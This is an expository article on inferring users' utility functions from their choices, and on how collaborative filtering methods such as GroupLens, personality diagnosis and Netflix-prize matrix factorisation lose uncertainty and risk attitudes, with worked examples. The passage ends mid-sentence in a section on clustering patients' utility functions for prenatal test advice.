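# Inferring a user's utility function from choices, and what collaborative filtering leaves out when it decides for the user

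## Utility functions and what a choice says about them

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as past choices, ratings or answers to questions, usually so that a computer system can choose for that person or advise them. A program that helps a patient decide on medical tests and a website that picks films for a subscriber both need such an estimate. Since the 1990s researchers have built these programs in two rather separate traditions. Decision analysts try to estimate the person's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result so that the person prefers the action with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers. Builders of recommender systems more often use collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's response to an item from the responses of many users. Utility theory is older than both traditions, and much of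 it concerns what an observer can learn about a person from a choice.

### Order and strength of preference

An outcome is a possible result of a decision, described in as much detail as the person cares about. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first appeared in 1998) deals with advice about prenatal tests. Its outcomes are sequences of events that differ in the tests a woman has, whether she miscarries, the health of the child and her chances of conceiving again. Even the simplified model has 22 outcomes.

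A preference is a comparison between two outcomes in which the person ranks one above the other or is indifferent. Theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if the person can compare any two outcomes, and transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C should be willing to trade A for B and B for C, and then pay a little to get A back.

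When a person's preferences over a finite set of outcomes meet both conditions, an analyst can give each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Only the order of these numbers matters. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) points out that any increasing function of them represents the same preferences equally well. Averages of the numbers are therefore meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one coin toss is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is now the higher one. Choices between outcomes that are certain cannot settle which numbering is right, so an adviser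 who has seen only such choices often cannot tell whether a risky action is better than a safe one.

More information comes from choices that involve lotteries. A lottery, in this literature, is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, and most real actions are lotteries in this sense. The standard gamble uses one to measure a utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. An interviewer offers her Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and varies p until she no longer cares which she gets. Suppose that happens at p = 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then

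u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

Another traveller with the same ranking might be indifferent at p = 0.1, because she finds Bangkok barely better than Amsterdam. We could not distinguish these two people by their choices between guaranteed holidays, however many we observed.

People find it hard to name an exact point of indifference, so Chajewska and colleagues preferred yes-or-no questions. They asked whether someone would prefer an outcome to a lottery with probability c of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, a yes puts the outcome's utility above c and a no puts it at or below c. If the first traveller says yes to Bangkok at c = 0.6 and no at c = 0.8, the interviewer knows after two questions that its utility is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.8.

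All this presumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action a, with o running over the outcomes,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the assumption follows from conditions on a person's preferences. They added continuity and independence to completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that for any outcome ranked between two others, there is some lottery between those two that the person likes exactly as much. Independence means that if two lotteries share a component, that component doesn't affect which of them she prefers. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if she always acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some fixed utility function.

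Independence is the contentious one. The French economist Maurice Allais described choices in 1953 that many people make and that break it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version there are 100 tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Yet many of them also prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, where all the other tickets pay nothing. Under expected utility, the first preference requires

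0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires exactly the reverse. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both. Decision theorists still argue over whether the people or the axiom should give way. For anyone who wants to infer utilities the practical trouble is plainer: a program can fit a utility function to such a person, but the function will get at least one of her choices wrong.

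People also disagree about what the numbers measure when they do fit. "Strength of preference" here means strength as shown by the risks a person will take, which also reflects her attitude to risk itself. *Expected utility* (2002) recalls that Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases where the probabilities aren't given, warned against confusing this utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. It also recalls that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The narrow sense is enough for a system that must choose among risky actions, because the numbers were designed for such choices. It is less clear that they measure how much more someone would enjoy one film than another.

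### Scale, zero point and the cost of a wrong guess

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The interviewer could have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have been 4. The ratio between gaps stays the same: on either scale, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok.

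A person's choices do not determine the scale of their utility function, which matters when comparing people. Two travellers may give identical answers to every possible gamble, and an observer could not tell from those answers that one would be delighted with Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option. Any method that pools utility functions from many people must first put them on a common scale, usually by normalisation, which gives the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. But the worst outcome on a list may be a disaster for one person and a nuisance for another. Chajewska and colleagues followed a common practice in medicine and used the decision maker's death as the worst outcome, presuming that death is equally bad for everyone. Their best outcome was the birth of a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy, with full knowledge throughout that no disease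 affects the baby. The presumption about death is a convention that no standard gamble could confirm.

With a scale in place it becomes possible to say what a mistaken estimate costs. The utility loss is the expected utility that the user gives up, by her own utility function, when the system's chosen action replaces the best one. Write u for her true utility function and v for the system's estimate. Then

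utility loss = EU_u(best action according to u) − EU_u(best action according to v).

Both terms use the true function u. The estimate matters only through the action it leads to.

The first traveller's utility for Bangkok is 0.75, but suppose a booking program estimates it at 0.5. The program must choose between Bangkok and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam. It chooses the lottery because the lottery's expected utility is 0.6, which is higher than its estimate for Bangkok, and she loses 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. If the chance of Cardiff had been 0.9, she would have preferred the lottery too, and the same error would have caused no loss. The loss also depends on the direction of the error. If her true utility were 0.5 and the estimate 0.75, the program would choose Bangkok over the original lottery, and she would lose 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

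Chajewska and colleagues had a good reason to measure error this way instead of by the plain distance between two lists of utilities. Plain distance gives every outcome equal weight, but a miscarriage is much less probable than a healthy birth, so an error in its utility changes the expected utility of a plan less than an equal error in the utility of a healthy birth.

### Choices as evidence

A standard gamble requires an interview, but economists mostly have records of what people bought. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on those records alone. He wanted to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan G. Isaac's course notes), though by 1947 he allowed that the two approaches could complement each other.

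The idea became known as revealed preference. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that a consumer who chose bundle x when she could also have had bundle y, perhaps because y was cheaper, reveals a preference for x over y. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, she cannot reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to longer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Both men assumed that the economist could observe a consumer's demand at every price. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and proved that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it passes a slightly relaxed test for cycles.

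The second part of Afriat's theorem says that if any utility function fits the record (setting aside trivial flat ones), then so does a continuous and concave one in which more is always better. Ordinary shopping data, however plentiful, therefore can't show that the consumer's true function lacks these properties. The test can establish whether some utility function would explain the purchases, but not which one is the consumer's.

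Philosophers disagree about how preference relates to choice. On a strict reading of revealed preference, preferring x means choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. This second view is better suited to acting on someone's behalf because it allows for mistakes. If a choice is only evidence of what she prefers, a slip of the finger or a misread label need not count as a change in her values.

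And people do make inconsistent choices. Benavoli distinguishes several causes. The options may be so close in value that the person cannot tell them apart. Some random disturbance may creep in when she judges them. Or she may have more than one utility function at work, like someone who wants a cool house for exercise and a warm one for relaxing. The most common remedy deals with random disturbance: assume that the person compares utilities with a random error added to each. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the noisy-choice rule, which goes back to Duncan Luce's work of 1959 and which Daniel McFadden developed for economics in the 1970s. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β·u(a)):

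P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b)),

where b runs over all the options on offer, a included. For a lottery, expected utility takes the place of u.

The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably a person picks the better option. When the traveller chooses between Bangkok (utility 0.75) and the lottery (0.6), she picks each half the time if β = 0. She picks Bangkok 54% of the time if β = 1, about 82% if β = 10, and almost always if β = 50. Only the product of β and the utilities enters the formula, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the utilities have been normalised.

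Under this rule, the odds that a person picks a over b depend on how far apart the two utilities are. Repeated choices between outcomes that are certain therefore give information about the strength of a preference, which error-free choices between them could not. But this information is only as reliable as the rule's assumption about errors. If an analyst holds β fixed, someone who chooses carelessly because little is at stake may appear to have almost no preference.

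### From choices to probabilities over utility functions

When choices are noisy, no single choice proves anything about a utility function, so it is natural to assign probabilities to the possible functions. The prior is the set of probabilities the system assigns before it has any evidence about this user. After each choice or answer, the system uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the functions that made the response likely and lower the rest. The updated probabilities are the posterior over utilities.

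Suppose the booking program assigns equal probability to the traveller's utility for Bangkok being 0.75 or 0.5, and sets β to 10. She then chooses Bangkok over the lottery with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff. She would do that 82% of the time if her utility were 0.75 and about 27% of the time if it were 0.5, so the probability that it is 0.75 rises from 50% to about 75%. If she made the same choice again, it would rise to about 90%. If the program's model had treated choices as error-free, the first choice would have ruled out 0.5.

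Having too few comparisons can also leave a utility function uncertain, even when the answers contain no noise. Benavoli simulates a woman, Alice, who compares pairs of room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees and answers without error. The prior favours utility functions that give neighbouring temperatures similar values. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the posterior leaves open whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it makes her preference for 20 almost certain, although she has never compared the two directly.

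Many systems discard this information and keep only a point estimate, a single best guess at a utility or rating without its uncertainty. The booking program's most likely value for Bangkok is 0.75 after the first choice and stays at 0.75 after the second. A program that stored only that number would have no record that its confidence had grown, or that after the first choice it still had a one in four chance of being wrong.

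Later work addresses two questions. The first is how to infer a user's utility function at all, since answering a full set of standard gambles over even 22 outcomes is long and tedious. The second is how to act while the function is still uncertain. A system could trust the point estimate, average an action's expected utility over all the utility functions the user might have, or ask the user another question when the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the burden of asking.

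## Predicting one person's ratings from other people's

Collaborative filtering avoids the interview that a standard gamble requires. A subscriber only has to rate some films, and the program predicts her other ratings without information about what the films are about.

### Filling in a table

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described one of the first automatic systems of this kind. The system served readers of Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards that then had more than 8,000 newsgroups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and servers used the ratings to predict how much other readers would like the same articles, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later tested an enhanced version for seven weeks with 250 users and over 20,000 articles.

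Resnick and colleagues treated prediction as filling in the empty cells of a table with a column for each person and a row for each article. In the table below, which is modeled on their example, Ken has not yet read article 5.

| Article | Ken | Lee | Meg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 5 | ? | 2 | 5 |

The program first measures how far Ken agrees with each of the others. It uses the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for people whose ratings move in opposite directions to +1 for people whose ratings move together. Ken and Lee both average 3 on the four articles they share. Ken's departures from that average are −2, +2, −1 and +1, and Lee's are +1, −1, +2 and −2. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding gives −8, and dividing by √(10 × 10), where each 10 is one reader's sum of squared departures, gives a correlation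 of −0.8. Ken's correlation with Meg is +1. The prediction starts from Ken's average and adds the other readers' departures from theirs, weighted by the correlations:

prediction = 3 + [−0.8 × (2 − 3) + 1 × (5 − 3)] / (0.8 + 1) = 4.56.

Lee's low mark raises the article's predicted rating for Ken because the two usually disagree. The method also works despite some differences in how people use the scale. If one reader gives only marks from 3 to 5 and another only marks from 1 to 3, their ratings can still correlate perfectly, and a 5 from the first then predicts a 3 for the second.

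Meg's weight is somewhat suspect, though, because she and Ken share only two articles. A correlation over two articles is always +1 or −1 unless one of them gave both the same mark. *A Collaborative Filtering Algorithm and Evaluation Metric* (McLaughlin and Herlocker, 2004) sensibly reduces weights based on few shared items. But the output is still one number, and Ken can't tell from it how much evidence was used.

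### Classes, personality types and hidden factors

Neighbour methods search the whole table for every prediction. Other methods first summarise the table in a model. One of the models in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 2013; first published in 1998) sorts users into classes and assumes that, within a class, a person's rating of one item tells us nothing more about her rating of another. Statisticians call this assumption naive Bayes. It makes the arithmetic easy:

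P(class | ratings) ∝ (the class's share of users) × Π P(rating | class),

where Π multiplies over all the items the user has rated. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and 60% of one class and 20% of the other would give a certain western a 5. A user who gives it a 5 belongs to the first class with probability 0.75. If the two classes give another film 4.6 and 2.2 on average, her predicted rating is 0.75 × 4.6 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 4.0. The program finds these classes in the ratings themselves, so their members share a pattern of ratings and nobody has measured their utilities.

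Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues (2013), in *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, took the idea to its limit of one class per recorded user. They assumed that everyone has a "true" rating for each title and reports it with a random error, which follows a bell curve of width σ (sigma). A new user is equally likely, before she rates anything, to share the true ratings of any of the n people in the database. After she has rated some titles,

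P(she matches person i) ∝ (1/n) × Π exp(−(her rating − i's rating)² / 2σ²).

The program then averages over all n people to get a probability for each rating she might give a new title, but it returns only the most probable rating.

Pennock and colleagues tested their method on EachMovie, a collection of film ratings from 0 to 5, using 5,000 people for training and 4,119 for testing. Given all but one of a test user's ratings, the method predicted the missing one with an average error of 0.965 points, against 0.999 for the correlation method. Its advantage was larger when only two ratings were given, with an average error of 1.040 against 1.296.

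The next large advance came from a contest. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for predictions 10% more accurate than its own, and released about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers. Many entrants used matrix factorisation. This method gives each user u a short list of numbers p_u and each film i a list q_i of the same length, and predicts

r̂(u,i) = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i.

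Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how generous the user is compared with other people, and b_i is how well people like the film in general. The last term multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. One entry might turn out to measure how violent a film is and how much a user enjoys violence, but the program finds the numbers for itself and they need not have such a neat meaning. It looks for the values that minimise

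Σ [ (r(u,i) − r̂(u,i))² + λ(b_u² + b_i² + ‖p_u‖² + ‖q_i‖²) ],

where the sum runs over the known ratings r(u,i) and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in p. The term with λ (lambda) discourages extreme values that only a few ratings support. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, blended many models and in 2009 took the prize with a root-mean-square error of 0.8567, against 0.9525 for Netflix's system. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the ratings a person might give. Contestants therefore gained nothing by reporting how uncertain they were.

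Most people rate few items, so builders also infer ratings from behaviour. For CiteSeer, an online library of computer science papers, Pennock and colleagues gave a paper 2 points when a reader added it to her profile, 1 when she downloaded it and half a point when she viewed its details, and subtracted a point when she ignored a recommendation for it. The rounded total became her "rating" of the paper. They chose the weights by intuition and didn't try to optimise them. There is a separate dispute, which grew with the large platforms, about whether a system should try to increase clicks and viewing time at all.

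### What a single predicted rating hides

Suppose two neighbours resemble the user equally, and each gives films an average rating of 3. One rates a film 5 and the other rates it 1, while both rate a second film 3. The predicted rating is 3 for both films, although the neighbours disagree sharply about the first and both mildly like the second.

Whether this harms the user depends on her utility function. Suppose a film she would rate 5 has utility 1, a film she would rate 1 has utility 0, and she is equally likely to react like either neighbour. The divisive film then has an expected utility of 0.5. If a film she would rate 3 has utility 0.7, she loses 0.2 in expected utility when the program picks the divisive film. If a film she would rate 3 has utility 0.3, she loses 0.2 when it picks the safe one. At 0.5, the two films are equally good choices, and the point estimate omits nothing relevant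 to this decision. The difference between the films might still matter if she could easily find out which neighbour she takes after, since only the divisive film can turn out to be a 5.

Personality diagnosis can distinguish the two films, but how well depends on the noise level σ. With σ = 1 and ratings from 1 to 5, it gives the divisive film an 8% chance of a 3 and the safe film a 40% chance. Pennock and colleagues tuned σ by hand to 2.5 on EachMovie. With that value, the chances become 21% and 23%, and 3 is the most probable rating for both films. A noise level chosen to make point predictions accurate can therefore hide disagreement that might matter for a decision.

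McLaughlin and Herlocker found a more common kind of trouble when they ran a film recommender. An obscure film that a handful of people have seen and all rated 5 gets the highest possible prediction, while a film that hundreds have loved falls short of it as soon as one of them gives it a 4. Lists of top recommendations therefore filled up with films hardly anyone had heard of. Their remedy, the Belief Distribution Algorithm, turns each neighbour's rating into a set of probabilities over possible ratings, expressed as distances from that neighbour's average. It then computes

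d′ = [ s + Σ (w·d + (1 − w)·s) ] / (N + 1),

where d is the neighbour's distribution, w is her similarity to the user, N is the number of neighbours and s is a uniform distribution, which treats every value as equally likely. Weak neighbours and small numbers of neighbours both leave the result close to uniform. A user can then ask for films that are very likely to deserve a 4 or 5, or just for films that are unlikely to be bad.

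They tested the method on 100,000 ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Of the films in a standard neighbour method's top 20, only 2.3% were ones the user had rated 4 or 5. The new method did several times better over most of the range they measured, although its average prediction error was higher, at 0.856 points against 0.795. The comparison is biased because they counted every unrated film as a bad recommendation, which rewards any method that favours popular films. They defended this choice by arguing that people lose confidence in a list if they recognise nothing on it.

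Matrix factorisation can keep its uncertainty too. In 2008 Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Andriy Mnih applied a Bayesian version to the Netflix data. Their program draws many plausible sets of user and film lists from a posterior instead of settling on one set, as the usual method does. The spread of the resulting predictions shows how uncertain each predicted rating is. So builders of collaborative filtering systems did not have to discard the uncertainty. They mostly did so because they wanted a number to sort by, and because contests and benchmarks scored them on that number.

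### Why a rating is not a utility

The step from 3 stars to 4 may not matter as much to someone as the step from 4 to 5, and ratings don't show what risks that person would take to get a higher-rated film. Carenini (2005), in *User-Specific Decision-Theoretic Accuracy Metrics for Collaborative Filtering*, checked this by presenting 15 students and staff at a Canadian university with standard gambles in which the best outcome was a film rated 5 and the worst was a film rated 0. Their utilities for the same rating varied considerably.

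This is hard to see in averages. *Exploring more Realistic Evaluation Measures for Collaborative Filtering* (Carenini and Sharma, 2004) reports average utilities of about 0.14, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.84 for films rated 1, 2, 3 and 4, close to a straight line from 0 to 1. For someone with those utilities, the divisive film would be worth (1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.57 and the safe one 0.59, so she would hardly care which she got. Treating ratings as utilities may therefore do little harm for a typical viewer but more for particular viewers.

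Comparing people raises a further difficulty, because a neighbour's scale may differ from the user's. In another paper of 2000, *Social choice theory and recommender systems*, Pennock, Horvitz and C. Lee Giles adapted Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem about voting to this problem. They asked what a collaborative filter can do if it meets four conditions on how it ranks the items that the user hasn't rated:

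- Universal domain: the filter gives an answer for every possible table of ratings.
- Unanimity: if all the other people rate one item above another, the filter ranks it higher for the user.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the predicted order of two unrated items doesn't depend on how other people rated a third one.
- Scale invariance: stretching or shifting one person's ratings leaves the predicted order unchanged.

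If the user has at least three unrated items, the only filter that meets all four conditions copies the preferences of a single other person. The user's past ratings can determine who that person is, but nobody else can overrule that person's strict preferences. If we weaken scale invariance so that each person's ratings may shift by a different amount but everyone's must stretch by the same factor, the filter has to rank items by a weighted average of other people's ratings. Averaging several neighbours' ratings therefore assumes that one point on the scale means as much to one neighbour as to another.

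Independence looks like the easiest condition to give up, but without it, a neighbour's rating of a third film can reverse the filter's ranking of two others. This can happen if a filter rescales each person's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, much as decision analysts normalise utilities, and then adds the rescaled ratings of two neighbours who are equally similar to the user. Ann uses the whole range from 1 to 5 and gives X a 5 and Y a 3, which become 1 and 0.5. Bob has given only 2s and 3s so far, and his 2 for X and 3 for Y become 0 and 1. Y therefore ranks first, with 1.5 to X's 1. If Bob then gives a third film a 5, his 3 for Y becomes 1/3 and his 2 for X stays at 0, so X ranks first, with 1 to Y's 0.83.

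That reversal breaks the independence condition, but it seems reasonable, because Bob's 5 showed that the step from 2 to 3 was small for him. The theorem depends on treating a neighbour's scale as unknowable, whereas a real filter can infer something about it from his other ratings, including those of items the user has also rated. But those ratings show only how he spreads his marks. Like the travellers' answers to gambles, they can't show whether he enjoys a film as much as Ann does.

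### Scoring the decision

Researchers have usually compared these methods by mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Carenini and Sharma objected that this measure ignores how people use predictions to decide what to watch. Suppose a viewer watches a film only if its predicted rating is above 3.5. If the program predicts 0 for a film she would rate 2, the error is two points, but she is still right to skip it. If it predicts 3 for a film she would rate 4, the error is only one point, but she misses a film she would have enjoyed.

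They proposed a measure called user gain. Let θ (theta) be the predicted rating at which she decides to watch. For a film whose true rating is o,

gain = o − θ if the prediction is at least θ, and θ − o otherwise.

The gain from a decision is the distance between o and θ, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. If we treat ratings as utilities and θ as the value of doing something else, the utility loss from a wrong decision is that same distance. Average gain is then a fixed amount minus twice the average utility loss, so both measures rank methods the same way.

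Carenini and Sharma used the average threshold from a questionnaire, 2.98, for everyone in the EachMovie data. They compared the correlation method, personality diagnosis and a noisy-sensor model that Sharma had developed with David Poole. In one test the program had all but one of a user's ratings, and in another it had only two.

| Method | Error, all but one known | Gain, all but one known | Error, two known | Gain, two known |
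|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-sensor model | 0.893 | 0.71 | 1.012 | 0.52 |
| Personality diagnosis | 0.964 | 0.58 | 1.039 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | 0.999 | 0.78 | 1.296 | 0.37 |

Correlation has both the largest error and the largest gain in the all-but-one test. With two ratings known, personality diagnosis comes within 0.03 of the lowest error but produces almost no gain. Carenini and Sharma explained the success of correlation by its precision on films that people rated 3, close to the threshold. This is hard to accept because, under their own formula with the threshold θ at 2.98, a wrong decision about a film rated 3 loses only 0.02, so precision on those films can barely affect the result. The reversal is clear enough, whatever caused it, and a designer who picks the method with the smallest error may get worse decisions.

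The measure still applies one borrowed threshold to thousands of people and treats rating points as utilities. In his later paper, Carenini replaced the points with each user's own utilities, and the sharp threshold with a probability of watching that rises smoothly with the predicted rating. He had no dataset with both ratings and the raters' utility functions, so he left the comparison of algorithms for later.

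### Other people's purchases or the user's own

A program could estimate a user's utility function from her own choices alone. Ariely, Lynch and Aparicio (2004), in *Learning by Collaborative and Individual-Based Recommendation Agents*, compared this approach with collaborative filtering in a simulation, where they could set every consumer's utility function. Each of 1,000 products had scores on three attributes, and a consumer's utility for a product was the sum of its scores, weighted by how much she valued each attribute. She bought a recommended product if its utility exceeded a threshold that varied randomly between occasions. A community of 180 consumers, 20 from each of nine segments whose members had similar weights, had already judged all the products.

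Then 200 new consumers each received 100 recommendations. For each one, the program drew 20 products and recommended the one it ranked highest. The individual agent used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the consumer's three weights from her own purchases and refusals. A nearest-neighbour agent based its recommendations on the community members whose purchases most resembled hers. A clustering agent assigned her to one of nine groups and recommended whatever that group bought most. Random recommendations succeeded 20% of the time.

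The individual agent lagged behind both collaborative agents until about the twentieth trial. In the long run its success rate approached 80%, against 58% for nearest neighbours and 50% for clustering. When Ariely and colleagues tripled the variance of the buying threshold, the long-run rates fell to 71%, 39% and 40%.

The clustering agent was also slow to correct its first guesses. It began by putting each consumer in a random group, which had a one in nine chance of being right, yet 29.5% of consumers were still in that group after 100 trials. The agent kept recommending the current group's favourite. When a consumer refused it, her refusal was consistent with several other groups, so it gave little help in choosing among them. An agent that always acts on its best guess therefore limits what it can learn, a problem that later work on exploration addresses directly.

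Results were more mixed when tastes changed. Partway through some runs, Ariely and colleagues moved the new consumers' average attribute weights from 50, 35 and 15 to 35, 15 and 50. They concluded that the individual agent is harmed less by such a change. After a change at trial 20, it recovered well, with an estimated long-run success rate of 70%, compared with 68% for nearest neighbours, though the latter estimate had a wide margin of error. After a change at trial 50, the individual agent still had the best success rate at first, about 27% against 13% for clustering and 5% for nearest neighbours. But its estimated long-run rate was 38%, less than half of what it reached with stable tastes, and Ariely and colleagues noted that it had the largest overall drop. The agent was still giving full weight to 50 trials of outdated choices. They suggested that an agent should give recent choices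 more weight, or discard old ones when its success rate falls below the expected level.

The simulation favoured the individual agent by giving it every product's score on every attribute that mattered. Few shops know what makes a novel enjoyable, and an agent that lacked the important attributes might never perform as well as the collaborative agents. The simulation favoured the collaborative agents by assuming that the community had judged every product and that the analyst knew the number of segments, neither of which is true in practice. All the agents acted on point estimates, so the main comparison is about whose choices to learn from and can't measure the benefit of keeping a posterior.

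### Ratings that people choose not to give

All these methods learn from the ratings that people happened to give. In 1994, Resnick and colleagues warned that if readers rate only the articles one program recommended, nobody can fairly compare that program with another, which might have led them to different articles they would have liked. For their next trial, the researchers asked participants to read and rate every article in a common set.

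*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012), first published in 2007, measured how large the problem can be. Ratings are missing at random if, given the ratings we can see, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, could rate songs as they heard them. In a three-week survey in 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They focused on 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs from that set by choice.

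Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. About 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. For songs they loved, 94% said they rated "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Listeners could also steer their stations towards music they liked, so they heard fewer songs they disliked. A change of mood between the radio and the survey seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the two ratings agreed well in the roughly 1,700 cases where people had rated the same song in both settings.

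If half the listeners would give a song a 5 and half would give it a 3, the true average is 4. But if 90% of the first group rate it and only 40% of the second group do, the recorded ratings average about 4.4. The usual test of predictions doesn't reveal this error, because researchers check the predictions against recorded ratings they held back, which have the same bias. Marlin and colleagues added a second part to a model of user classes, in which the chance of seeing a rating depends on its value. This significantly improved predictions for the randomly chosen songs.

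Keeping a distribution over ratings would not have solved this problem. If a program applied Bayes' rule to LaunchCast's ordinary ratings and treated the missing ones as missing at random, it would assign higher and higher probability to listeners liking songs they would find dull.

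## Assigning a new user to a class of known utility functions

Other people's ratings are easy to collect, but they don't show what risks anyone would take. Chajewska and colleagues used other people's utility functions instead. Their 1998 method uses a new patient's answers to a few yes-or-no questions to assign her to a class of earlier patients, then recommends what would be best for a representative member of that class.

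### Advice on prenatal tests

Chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and amniocentesis can both detect Down's syndrome during pregnancy. CVS is more accurate and doctors can perform it earlier, but it carries a higher risk of miscarriage. A miscarriage or a termination may also reduce a woman's chances of conceiving again. A strategy is a complete plan, such as having CVS first, having follow-up amniocentesis only if CVS finds a problem, and ending the pregnancy only if both tests find one. Chajewska and colleagues used a simplified version of PANDA, a decision model from Stanford, which gives the probability of each of the 22 outcomes under each strategy. Those probabilities depend on the patient's history, which in the simplified version is just her age.

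The best strategy also depends on what the patient values. Instead of finding that out, clinicians had often applied one "universal" utility function to everybody. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) traces the blanket recommendation of testing for women over 35 to this practice.

A full interview is the alternative, but interviewers in this field covered only about ten outcomes an hour, according to *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first published in 2000). At that pace, 22 outcomes take more than two hours. Practitioners also reported that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

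Analysts usually shorten the interview by assuming that a utility function is a sum of separate parts, one for each attribute of an outcome. Chajewska and colleagues thought this assumption was unsafe here. A woman who has just miscarried will generally want to be able to conceive again, but we can't assume the same of a woman who has just had a healthy baby. The value of a future pregnancy therefore depends on how the current one ends, and a sum of separate parts can't represent that. They left the form of the utility function open and instead assumed that there are only a few kinds of patient.

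### Similarity as the cost of a swap

Their raw material was a database of utility functions, each a list of 22 numbers between 0 and 1. To group them, a program needs a measure of how different two functions are, and Chajewska and colleagues built theirs on utility loss. With s*(u, h) for the best strategy given utility function u and history h, the loss from using v in place of u is

UL(u, v | h) = EU_u(s*(u, h) | h) − EU_u(s*(v, h) | h).

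The loss depends on whose function stands in for whose. For a symmetric distance they averaged the two directions:

d(u, v | h) = [UL(u, v | h) + UL(v, u | h)] / 2.

The travellers from earlier show how this differs from the plain distance between two lists of utilities. They choose between Bangkok and a lottery worth 0.6 to everyone. Two travellers who value Bangkok at 0.75 and 0.95 both prefer to go there, so either could follow advice meant for the other and lose nothing, and their distance is 0. Two who value it at 0.55 and 0.75 also differ by 0.2, but they prefer different options. The first would lose 0.05 by following advice meant for the second, and the second would lose 0.15 by following advice meant for the first, so their distance is the average, 0.1.

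This measure violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. If three travellers value Bangkok at 0.4, 0.61 and 0.8, the distance from the first to the second is 0.105 and from the second to the third is 0, but from the first to the third it is 0.2. Someone who is nearly indifferent can therefore be close to people who would be harmed by following each other's advice.

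### Clusters and prototypes

The program starts with every utility function in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, recomputes the distances and repeats until it reaches a chosen number of clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one function from each, so one borderline function can't cause two incompatible clusters to merge.

The method clusters the utility functions separately for each history. Chajewska and colleagues considered averaging the distances over all ages, which would have produced one set of clusters for everybody, but rejected this for medicine because a strategy that is good on average may be badly wrong for a patient in an unusual situation. Each clustering still uses the whole database, because they assumed that a woman's utility function doesn't depend on her history, so the same functions could be used for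 a teenager and a woman of 45.

Each cluster then needs a prototype, the one member whose utility function will stand for the rest. The program picks the member whose advice would cost the others least in total:

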